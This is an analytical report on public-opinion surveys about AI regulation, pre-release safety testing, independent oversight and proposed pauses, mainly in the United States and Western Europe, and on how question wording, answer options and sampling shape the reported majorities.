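# What publics in different countries want from AI safety testing and oversight

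## What the surveys ask and how they are run

Surveys of public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) ask people how they feel about the technology, how they expect it to affect their lives, whom they trust to control it and, less often, which rules they want. Polling firms, universities, governments, think tanks and campaign groups run them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, draws on a database of about 1,800 questions in 218 studies from 2014 to 2023.

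The overview found general support for careful management of AI, for regulation and for international rules, but low to moderate trust in the companies and governments that would have to manage it. British polls from 2023 show both the support for regulation and the lack of trust. In a September Ipsos poll, 60% said their government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 3% said it was doing too much. In a May YouGov poll, 69% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 66% had little or no confidence that technology companies would develop it responsibly.

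Dreksler and colleagues reviewed mainly American and British evidence, did not search for it systematically, and urge caution in applying the findings to other regions. Their result also leaves open whether a majority for "regulation" agrees on particular safety practices or feels little more than unease and a sense that somebody should be in charge.

### The dispute over slowing AI

The pace of AI development became an open political dispute in September 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower gains in the capabilities of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time)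 so that safety work could keep up. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Two days later, President Donald Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX" and described efforts to limit AI as a conspiracy that pleased only China (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay, which also urged continued limits on chip sales to China, by condemning "fearmongering" and confrontation (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). Its spokesperson did not reject slower development outright, though the state-run Global Times dismissed the essay as a plan to contain China. European governments replied that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026), although Amodei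 had not proposed a halt. At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

Dreksler and colleagues warned in early 2025 that AI might become more politicised, which could shift support for regulation. Surveys from before September 2026 measured opinion when most respondents had not heard a president or party leader take a prominent position on slowing AI.

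### The practices behind the word "regulation"

Regulation can mean anything from a label on AI-written text to a ban on building certain models. People who want only the label and people who want the ban can both say that AI should be regulated. Questions about specific practices distinguish these groups if each question covers only one practice.

Pre-release testing means safety tests that a model must undergo before the public can use it. Testers might check whether a model helps users build weapons or breaks into computer systems. A respondent who favours such tests has not said who should run them, who should see the results or what should happen when a model fails.

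In outside evaluation, people who do not work for the developer examine the model. In October 2023, the British government asked people in Britain and the United States whether they agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure that it is safe. Dreksler and colleagues report that 76% in Britain and 73% in the United States agreed, while 6% and 7% disagreed. But respondents could have agreed while assuming that the tests would be voluntary or would come after release.

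Amodei's essay describes a more demanding form of the practice. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with employee-level access, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, but a company that invites evaluators in can later withdraw their access. Independent oversight, meaning checks on developers by a body they do not control, avoids this weakness. The September accord shows how loosely people use the term, since a company's own board can oversee safety but is not independent of the company.

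With the power to block a release, officials could keep a model off the market after a bad test result, even if the developer disagreed with the tests. This power goes well beyond a right to inspect, and it requires trust in the officials, which the GovAI overview found to be low. Support for testing therefore does not establish support for this power.

Three other demands concern the speed or direction of development: a slowdown, a temporary pause, and a ban on a kind of AI. Proposals for a ban usually name superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. People can support one of these demands without supporting the others. One person might want to outlaw superintelligence and let every other kind of AI develop at full speed, while another might want everything to go slower and nothing outlawed. Amodei (2026) takes the second kind of position in *We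 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes a law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier, but calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pollster asks about "slowing or pausing" in a single question, the answer cannot show that a respondent with this view supports slowing but opposes pausing.

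Conditions in a survey question also make the answers harder to interpret. The GovAI overview reports that in August 2023, 57% of American adults said AI development should stop until a global ethical framework was in place. This is worded as a pause, but a respondent who doubts that governments will ever agree on such a framework has in effect endorsed a much longer stop.

### How the form of a question shapes the answer

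Most polls on AI rules use agree–disagree questions, which ask people to accept or reject one statement with no competing option. For example, 71% of people in an international survey of October 2022 disagreed with the statement "AI regulation is not needed" (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*). The negative wording makes this result somewhat more reliable, because acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, would have lowered the share who disagreed. Still, the statement is easy to reject because it mentions no drawback of regulation, no regulator and no particular rule.

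In a trade-off question, respondents choose between two goals or courses of action that each have arguments in their favor. YouGov put one to American voters in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, a US group that campaigns for regulation. In the wording that Dreksler and colleagues reproduce, some policymakers want government regulation of AI because "industry will move too quickly", while others think that "industry has more expertise and should self-regulate". When asked for their own view, 57% of respondents favored government regulation, 18% favored self-regulation, and 26% were unsure.

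In the same month, the same firm and sponsor asked American voters an agree–disagree question on nearly the same subject, and 82% agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. The 25-point gap between 82% and 57% does not isolate the effect of question form, because the questions also differ in content. A voter can distrust both executives and the government. But a headline writer could have used either figure as evidence that Americans want the government to regulate AI, and only the trade-off question covered that.

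Dreksler and colleagues observe that surveys seldom tell the public what a policy would cost or whether it is feasible alongside others. A trade-off question gives respondents some of this information, but its author chooses which drawback to mention. "Regulation or faster medical research" and "regulation or higher profits for technology firms" are both trade-offs, but they would probably produce different results. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between whole proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects those choices.

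The choice of answer options matters too. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 28% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI, 14% saw more benefits than risks, and 43% thought the two were about equal. The first two figures alone would show that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, but not that the largest group saw risks and benefits as balanced.

### Samples, weights and the margin of error

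Researchers draw a probability sample at random, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American institute, does this in the United States by picking residential addresses at random and inviting the people who live there to join a standing panel. Elsewhere it mostly telephones people or visits them at home. An opt-in panel is made up of people who sign up to answer online surveys, usually for a small reward. The polling firm selects among them so that the sample has roughly the right numbers of men and women, young and old. Opt-in panels are fast and cheap. Of 112 studies in the GovAI overview's database, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with quotas or some other adjustment, and 43% used online samples with no adjustment. Academic papers make up most of that database, so the shares are less informative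 about commercial polls.

Pollsters using either kind of sample then apply weights. For example, if graduates make up 50% of a sample but only 35% of the population, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person (35 divided by 50) and everyone else as 1.3 (65 divided by 50). If 80% of graduates and 60% of the others support a safety test, the raw result is 70% and the weighted result is 67%.

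Weighting corrects only for the traits that the pollster has measured and used. It cannot correct for graduates who join online panels being keener on technology than other graduates, and there is good reason to suspect a bias of this kind in surveys about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew's survey of 25 countries, found that people who use the internet almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and in every country more likely to have heard a lot about it. A sample recruited online starts with too many of these people, and the problem is worst where many people are offline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium, notes that Nigerian respondents in one large online survey were disproportionately urban and better educated than the population. According to the survey team, differences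 between countries remain after controlling for age and education, but those controls do not rule out bias from other traits, such as enthusiasm for technology.

The margin of error that accompanies most polls measures something narrower. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,000 respondents and an even split, *p* is 0.5, the square root is 0.0158, and the margin is 0.031, or about ±3 percentage points. If pollsters drew many fresh samples of 1,000, about 95% of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. Quadrupling the sample only halves the margin. The margin doubles to about ±6 points for a subgroup of 250, such as the supporters of one party, and is a little over ±4 points for the difference between two countries with 1,000 respondents each. Weighting widens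 all these margins somewhat because it counts some respondents more than others.

The margin-of-error formula covers only the chance variation that comes from drawing a random sample. It does not account for people the pollster could not reach or who refused to answer, loaded wording, question order, or translations that shift the meaning. Opt-in panels are not randomly drawn, so a margin reported for one assumes that the weighted panel behaves like a random sample. A poll with a reported margin of ±3 points can be wrong by 10. When two polls on AI disagree widely, the wording and the sample are the first things to check.

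### The main survey programmes

The table compares five organisations whose surveys supply many of the international figures on AI. Pew, Ipsos, and the accounting firm KPMG, working with the University of Melbourne, each use a single questionnaire across many countries. YouGov and the British research company Public First run many separate polls, and the table gives rounds from 2023.

| Programme | Countries | Mode | Date | What the AI questions cover |
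|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 25, without China | Telephone in 13, face to face in 10, randomly recruited panels in Australia and the US | January–June 2025 | Awareness, feelings and trust in regulators; not testing |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | 30 | Online | March–April 2025 | Mainly feelings and expectations; one statement on disclosing the use of AI |
| KPMG and University of Melbourne | 47 | Online | 2025 | Trust in AI, its use at work and how employers govern it |
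| YouGov | Britain; United States | Online panel | May and July 2023 | Confidence in companies and government; who should regulate |
| Public First | Britain; United States | Online panel | March 2023 | Support for particular uses of AI, from age checks to weapons |

The Ipsos survey is large, with 23,216 adults in its 2025 round, but its items do not address safety. Respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous", with which 52% agreed. The statement closest to a rule, that products using AI should have to disclose that they use it, drew 79% agreement, but a company could fully comply with such a rule without ever testing a model.

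Pew has the strongest samples in the table, with 28,333 respondents outside the United States and separate American samples of 3,605 and 5,023. It asks whether people trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. It does not ask what effective regulation means, so respondents in Nairobi and Berlin who both express trust may have quite different rules in mind.

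## United States: testing before release and the power to block a system

American pollsters have asked about specific rules that Pew's international survey leaves out, including testing before release and a government power to block a release. Several of these polls date from June 2026, when politicians and companies were arguing over the same rules. A new executive order had told federal agencies to develop a formally voluntary process for assessing frontier models. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Amodei responded by proposing mandatory third-party testing and letting governments block high-risk releases.

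### Disclosure, independent review and blocking

On 18 and 19 June, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults whether they supported or opposed three rules for AI companies. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found 89% support for each of two rules, one making companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems and the other requiring independent evaluators to review those systems before deployment. The third rule, which would let the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk", had 80% support according to a later summary, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Fewer people strongly supported blocking (45%) than disclosure (55%) or independent review (53%).

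The review question is much more precise than the British government's 2023 question about independent testing. Verasight specified the reviewers, the timing, and the systems covered, but not what would happen if the evaluators found a problem.

The blocking question described what would happen, but it assumed that the system had already been found to be risky. Anyone who opposed the rule had to accept the release of a system known to be risky. The question did not specify who would make the finding or how large the risk would have to be, and every powerful model poses some risk. The 80% figure is good evidence that people want the government to act on an established danger, but weaker evidence of what they would want if officials saw a danger and the company denied it.

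In Verasight's poll, 49% thought the government should have the final say on safety when AI companies disagree, 15% preferred the companies, and 35% were not sure. Verasight also asked about a real dispute between the government and Anthropic. Its *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) explains that the dispute concerned the safety of a new model. On 12 June, a week before the poll, the Commerce Department had used a rarely invoked authority to issue a directive to Anthropic, according to a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). Asked whom they trusted more to determine whether the model was safe, 30% of respondents chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while the other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

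Support for the government falls from 80% to 49% to 30% as the questions become more concrete, largely because the answer options change. The three questions about rules offered only degrees of support and opposition, so people without a view had to pick a side, while the questions about disputes let them say they were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion, about three in four would give the government the final say in general, and about two in three trusted it over Anthropic in the real case. But a large part of the 80% had probably not thought about the matter before, and their answers could change if a real dispute reached the news.

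Another item in the survey suggests how readily Americans support measures against AI companies. Half the sample read that a senator had proposed making these companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 69% of them supported the idea. In the other half, who read that the senator was Bernie Sanders, 64% did. Few respondents can already have had a settled opinion on such a drastic measure. Distrust of the industry probably explains some of the support, since 43% thought AI companies design the regulations they propose mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they do so mainly to protect the public. But disclosure and independent review were 20 points more popular than the stock transfer, and far more of their supporters felt strongly.

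### Mandatory standards, a ban or no regulation

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters a week earlier, on 10 and 11 June. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), most of the policy questions paired an option with the strongest objection to it, and the wording mentioned drawbacks such as slower innovation as well as dangers such as cyberattacks.

The main questions showed voters two of three policies at a time. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and to stop AI from evading human control. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. The third policy would ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The institute also asked voters to choose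 between required and voluntary review of the most capable models, and between government-led and company-led standards.

| Choice offered | More popular option | Less popular option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 20% |
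| Required or voluntary review | Required, 65% | Voluntary, 22% | 13% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | Government-led, 62% | Company-led, 24% | 14% |

Support for the ban was three times as high when the alternative was no regulation as when it was mandatory standards. The institute found the same pattern with local data centers, which 57% would ban if the alternative was a center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% if the alternative was a center with guardrails. A poll that offers only a ban or no regulation will therefore make Americans look much more supportive of a ban than they are. The "ban" is also closer to a pause, since it would end once research showed the systems were safe.

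The survey probably did not present the strongest objection to every option. Opponents of regulation usually argue that early rules would delay new drugs, keep small firms out of the market and help China, and the institute's own report lists such arguments in its introduction. A policy of leaving everything to users represents these arguments poorly, while the description of mandatory standards named two frightening dangers that the standards would prevent. The 78% to 8% result therefore probably overstates how far regulation would lead a well-argued alternative. The choice between required and voluntary review is more informative, because both options involve review and the government had just chosen the voluntary kind. Voters preferred required review by almost three to one, although support was lower among those under 35, at 50%.

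When the institute asked about individual proposals, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release and 13% opposed it, while 59% supported national-security testing by the federal government and 23% opposed it. Across eight questions about different forms of federal oversight, every version had majority support, ranging from 59% to 78%. A campaigner could therefore gain almost 20 points of support by choosing the most popular version rather than the least popular.

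Agree–disagree questions in the same survey produced even higher figures. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. But when mandatory standards were offered as an alternative, only 21% chose to bar more powerful systems until research proves them safe. The two questions set the limit at different levels of capability, so some people could consistently support the first limit and reject the second. But many people may have agreed with the first simply because they wanted some safeguard and the question offered no other.

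The most popular item in the survey, with 86% agreement, was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. The question did not specify a method. Regulators could restrict access to specialized chips, ensure that developers can withdraw a model from its users, or arrange to cut the power at data centers. These methods differ in cost and in whom they affect, so a person who wants an off switch may not support any particular one. Answers to questions about pre-release testing are more useful to lawmakers deciding what to require.

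The AI Policy Institute, which TIME describes as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, has a stake in these results. In the institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), an official of the AI Policy Network used polling from January to argue that "we need AI legislation now". The June sample came from opt-in panels, with a reported margin of ±4.2 points. In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and the results were close. This was a useful check on the panels, but not on whether the wording was slanted.

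### Polls by organisations that do not campaign for regulation

Quinnipiac University, the sole funder of its polls (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. The university released the results a day after Trump announced the voluntary accord with AI companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that the accord included third-party safety assessments, so it differs from the requirement in the poll mainly in being voluntary. However, requiring companies to meet an independent standard does not necessarily mean requiring independent testing, because an outside body could write the standard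 and let each company certify its own compliance.

Gallup asked more directly who should do the testing, in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72% said independent experts should test and evaluate AI systems before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. Respondents could choose more than one tester, so the answers do not show whom they would believe if the experts and the company disagreed. Given its focus, the think tank has little reason to exaggerate support for independent testing, and the 72% is almost identical to the 71% support for mandatory pre-release testing that the AI Policy Institute found.

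Other polls found similar support for AI regulation in general but did not ask about specific practices. In May 2026, Fox News interviewed 1,002 registered voters chosen at random from a national voter file. Balara (2026), *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% wanted regulation to prioritize protecting the public interest and 19% wanted it to prioritize promoting innovation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a probability-based panel of 1,320 adults in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. But when the center asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, a third of respondents were not sure, close to the 35% in Verasight's poll who were unsure who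 should have the final say on safety.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). This result does not measure support for a slowdown, though it is often mistaken for it. A person can think that AI is moving too fast and still doubt that the government could slow it, or prefer help for workers who lose their jobs.

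The evidence of public support for independent testing and safety standards does not depend on campaign groups. There is less evidence of support for a power to block a release. Quinnipiac, Gallup, Fox News, Annenberg and AP-NORC did not ask about it in these results, which leaves Verasight's question, where the risk is presented as already found. Verasight is a commercial firm that paid for the survey itself. It recruits its panel partly through random addresses and text messages and partly by targeting people online, so its sample falls between a probability sample and an opt-in panel.

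### Slower progress and competition with China

Support for safety rules stays high even when people are told that development could be slower. Quinnipiac's question mentioned this possibility, and 86% still wanted the standards. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose to keep the rules and 9% chose faster development, although Gallup did not ask which rules they had in mind.

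These questions are easier to answer than they look because most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so for them a slower pace is a benefit of regulation. The choice might have been harder for respondents who care about new medicines if Gallup had mentioned a delay in finding them.

The prospect of losing ground to China is a harder test of support for caution, because most Americans want their country to stay ahead. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that in a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored a careful approach that manages the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But voters could choose the careful approach without accepting that the United States would fall behind, and many may have expected the country to be careful and still stay ahead.

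In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about stricter AI rules that might hand the lead in AI to China. A majority preferred the stricter rules, according to Swartz (2026), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were more opposed than Democrats, but more Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when the stated drawback was that American companies would become less competitive globally. A majority in that survey also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress.

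Most Americans say it is important for the United States to lead in AI, but they might still accept rules that put the lead at risk, because many of them care about it only somewhat. In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and in Quinnipiac's, 69% said that staying ahead of China was important. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, offered more detailed answer options. It found that 43% thought it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, 34% thought it was somewhat important, and 22% thought it was not too important or not at all important. The first two groups add up to 77%, close to Gallup's figure, but almost half of these people said it was only somewhat important.

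Polls that asked about both issues found more concern about controlling AI than about competing with China. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. In Verasight's survey, 46% were very concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, and 25% were very concerned about falling behind China. These ratings make the Change Research result easier to believe, although they don't show that people would accept falling behind China to keep AI under control.

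It is less clear how firm the preference would be in practice. Change Research described the loss of the lead only as a possibility, which respondents could discount. Pew found that 36% of Americans already think China is more advanced in AI, while 12% think the United States is, and 33% are not sure. People who believe China is ahead would not think the United States has a lead to lose. Others may see no conflict between safety rules and keeping the lead. In an older AI Policy Institute poll that TIME reported, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and aggressive testing, while only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. A trade-off question that described a specific loss, such as a Chinese military advantage, would be a much harder test of support for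 safety rules.

### A pause until AI is "proven safe"

The best-known American survey result on pausing AI development comes from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on the development of advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute concluded that the public's preference for strong, independent oversight gave policymakers a clear mandate.

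The policy respondents supported depends on how they understood "proven safe." Some may have imagined a set of tests that a good model could pass within months, while others may have wanted proof that AI will never cause serious harm. No developer could provide that proof, so requiring it would be close to a permanent ban. The survey counted both groups together, as did the 2023 question about stopping AI until a global ethical framework is in place. Making the pause conditional on safety also makes it hard to oppose, because opposition can sound like saying that companies should press ahead with something unsafe.

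The survey's context may have increased support. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI that mentioned both the benefits supporters expect and the risks critics fear. They also rated reasons for and against developing each kind, including the potential extinction of humanity. If they did this before the pause question, extinction was fresher in their minds than it would be for most voters.

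Respondents rated each approach to AI development separately, so they could support conflicting ones. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and a pause had 64%, so at least 37% of the sample supported both. Some may have wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. That explanation works less well for respondents who work in AI. In that group, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least a few must have supported both. This looks like acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey items regardless of their content.

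Far fewer people want a stop when they have to choose one approach. In September 2026, Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for the pace of AI development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. This stop should have been more attractive than the Future of Life Institute's pause, because an evaluation is easier to complete than a proof, but fewer than half as many people chose it. The surveys are a year apart and used different samples, but the option to slow down probably explains most of the difference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on another September poll, also found that Americans want to slow development but not to stop it. Combining the 30% and the 47% into "slow or stop" is accurate, but it hides the fact that most of that group chose to slow down.

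Opposition is firmer when the question is about superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% wanted developers either never to build superhuman AI or to wait for proof that it is safe and controllable, including 30% of all respondents who chose "never". For expert-level AI, which would match skilled human professionals, 17% chose "never" and 40% wanted development to wait. A year later, Bryson Gillette found that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Opposing such projects does not necessarily mean wanting the government to forbid them.

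## Western countries: regulation even if it slows AI development

Quinnipiac and Gallup both found that Americans would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. In late 2025, YouGov asked people in eleven Western countries about a similar choice, using the same wording in each. The results show that Americans' views are fairly typical.

### YouGov's choice between regulation and free development

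Respondents chose which of two statements about AI development was closer to their view. One was that it is more important for governments to "put effective regulations in place, even if this slows down the development of AI". The other was that it matters more for new technology, including AI, to be "developed freely", even if the industry faces less regulation as a result. Respondents could also answer "don't know".

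In September 2025, YouGov asked the question in seven EU countries: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. A research paper for the firm by English, Posthofen and colleagues adds results for Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. The paper also covers Denmark, which took part only in a separate poll in August. In all eleven countries where the question was asked, a majority chose regulation and less than a quarter chose free development. The table includes the countries with the highest and lowest support for regulation.

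| Country | Regulation first | Free development | Don't know | Regulation, among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 14% | 88% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% | 82% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 15% | 84% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 26% | 73% |

The last column leaves out the undecided, which narrows the differences between countries. Spain is 14 points ahead of Germany in the first column but only 6 points ahead in the last, because twice as many Germans as Spaniards were undecided. Undecided respondents can also distort comparisons within a country. In YouGov's *European Political Monthly Survey Results* (2025) for Germany, 62% of men and 56% of women chose regulation, but 30% of women answered "don't know", against 14% of men. Among those who chose a side, 81% of women and 72% of men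 preferred regulation.

The British result is stable. YouGov's *Thinking about the development of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) repeated the question with 4,668 adults in February 2026, and the figures were 79%, 8% and 13%.

The wording probably favors the regulation side, though. It describes the rules as "effective", so people who doubt that their government could write effective rules cannot express that doubt. The stated drawbacks are also uneven. People who already think AI is moving too fast would not see slower development as a drawback. The drawback given for free development, a less regulated industry, adds little to the word "freely".

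YouGov's question also does not mention existing rules. Euronews (2025) reported that Spain was the country "most in favour of greater AI regulation" among the seven EU members, but YouGov did not ask about greater regulation. The European Union already had an AI Act, and a Spaniard who was content with it could have chosen the first statement. YouGov did ask whether existing rules for social media companies were "too tight", "too relaxed" or "about right". In Romania, 27% of respondents found the current EU rules too relaxed, 27% about right and 18% too tight. These figures concern a different industry, but they show that a country can have a majority for putting AI regulation first without a majority for tightening the rules on technology companies.

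YouGov contrasted its results with the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where European leaders favored less regulation and more investment. The poll suggests that voters would dislike a government that gave up effective rules to speed up AI development. But a government that simplified its rules could argue that they remained effective, and the poll contains no evidence against that claim.

### Enthusiasm about AI and support for regulation

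Support for regulation was not consistently lower in countries that like AI more. In Spain, 37% of adults felt positive about AI and 20% felt negative. Romanians were about equally enthusiastic, at 37% to 18%, but the share choosing regulation was 18 points lower in Romania. Britons like AI much less. In YouGov's August poll, 25% of them had a favorable view and almost four in ten had an unfavorable one, but Britain and Spain were only 5 points apart on regulation.

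In August, Spaniards thought by 49% to 18% that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, while Americans thought by 36% to 25% that the risks outweighed the benefits. Yet almost the same share in each country put regulation first, 73% in Spain and 71% in the United States.

Among age groups within a country, support for regulation also doesn't closely follow how positive people are about AI. In Romania, 37% or 38% of each age group was positive about AI, but regulation was the choice of 48% of people under 35, 53% of those aged 35 to 54 and 60% of those over 54. In Germany, 37% of people aged 35 to 54 were positive about AI, compared with 24% of people over 54, but similar shares of the two groups chose regulation (62% and 60%).

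These are group averages, so some enthusiasts may still be less keen on regulation than some skeptics. But surveys of how people in a country feel about AI, such as the Ipsos AI Monitor, are a poor guide to the AI policies they want. People who expect to rely on AI in hospitals or at work have a reason to want rules for it, while people who dislike AI may simply avoid using it.

### The Google survey: science and medicine or protected industries

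A survey from the same weeks seems to contradict YouGov's. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google between 22 September and 10 October 2025, in a project separate from its AI Monitor. When asked which of two goals was more important, "even if neither is exactly right", 58% chose "Fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation" and 41% chose "Protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation". Ipsos summarised the result as a lean towards innovation and reported the same pattern in its earlier surveys for Google.

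The 58% is an average across countries where support for innovation ranged from 46% in India to 71% in Nigeria, according to the full Ipsos results. Among Western countries, support was 67% in Poland and 65% in France, but a slight majority in Ireland (52%) favored protecting industries. Four of the countries in YouGov's table show how much the two surveys differ.

| Country | YouGov: regulation first | YouGov: free development | Ipsos: protecting industries through regulation | Ipsos: advances through innovation |
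|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 8% | 46% | 54% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 46% | 54% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 44% | 53% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 37% | 63% |

The option that mentions regulation is between 22 and 32 points less popular in the Ipsos survey than in the other firm's. Events cannot explain this in Germany or Spain, where the two firms interviewed people at the same time. Sampling is also an unlikely explanation. The innovation option led in the United States too, where Ipsos used a panel recruited as a probability sample. Elsewhere, it used online panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people as they browse the web.

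The size of the reversal is less certain than its direction. Outside the United States, Ipsos gives its national figures an uncertainty of about ±5 points after weighting, so the 54% for innovation in Britain and Spain is compatible with an even split, but Germany's larger lead is not. YouGov's survey found a large majority for regulation, while Ipsos found a close division in Britain and Spain, a modest majority for innovation in the United States and a clear one in Germany.

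YouGov offered a "don't know" option and Ipsos did not. This changes the percentages but cannot have caused the reversal. If every undecided respondent in YouGov's survey had chosen free development, regulation would still have led by 78% to 22% in Britain and 59% to 41% in Germany. Most of the difference must come from how the two firms described the options.

### How the wording reverses the majority

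YouGov did not say what regulation was for, so respondents who wanted to test dangerous models, protect children or save jobs could all choose the same option. Ipsos specified a narrow purpose, protecting industries, so people who wanted regulation to prevent accidents or crime had no option that fitted.

Other answers in the Google survey suggest that this omission mattered. Of eight concerns about AI, respondents rated its use by "bad actors" for harmful and illegal activities highest, with an average of 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. A regulation option that mentioned preventing such misuse would have addressed their strongest worry. The word "industries" may also have put some people off, because it suggests established companies seeking protection from competition more than workers or patients.

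The innovation side, by contrast, was more attractive in the Ipsos question. YouGov attached no benefit to free development, while Ipsos linked it to advances in science and medicine, which are among the most popular things AI could bring. When respondents in the Google survey rated eight uses of AI, faster progress in science and medicine averaged 7.1 out of 10, almost as high as the top-rated use, helping people with impairments. In YouGov's August poll, more people saw a positive than a negative effect on healthcare in all nine countries, by 21 to 50 points. Ipsos therefore asked people to weigh a popular benefit against a purpose of regulation that few would name first.

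The two goals in the Ipsos question do not conflict, because a government could help industries that AI disrupts and also encourage medical research. YouGov told respondents that regulation might slow AI down, but Ipsos did not tell its respondents that protecting industries would delay medicines. A respondent who chose medicine may have wanted both goals and ranked medicine higher.

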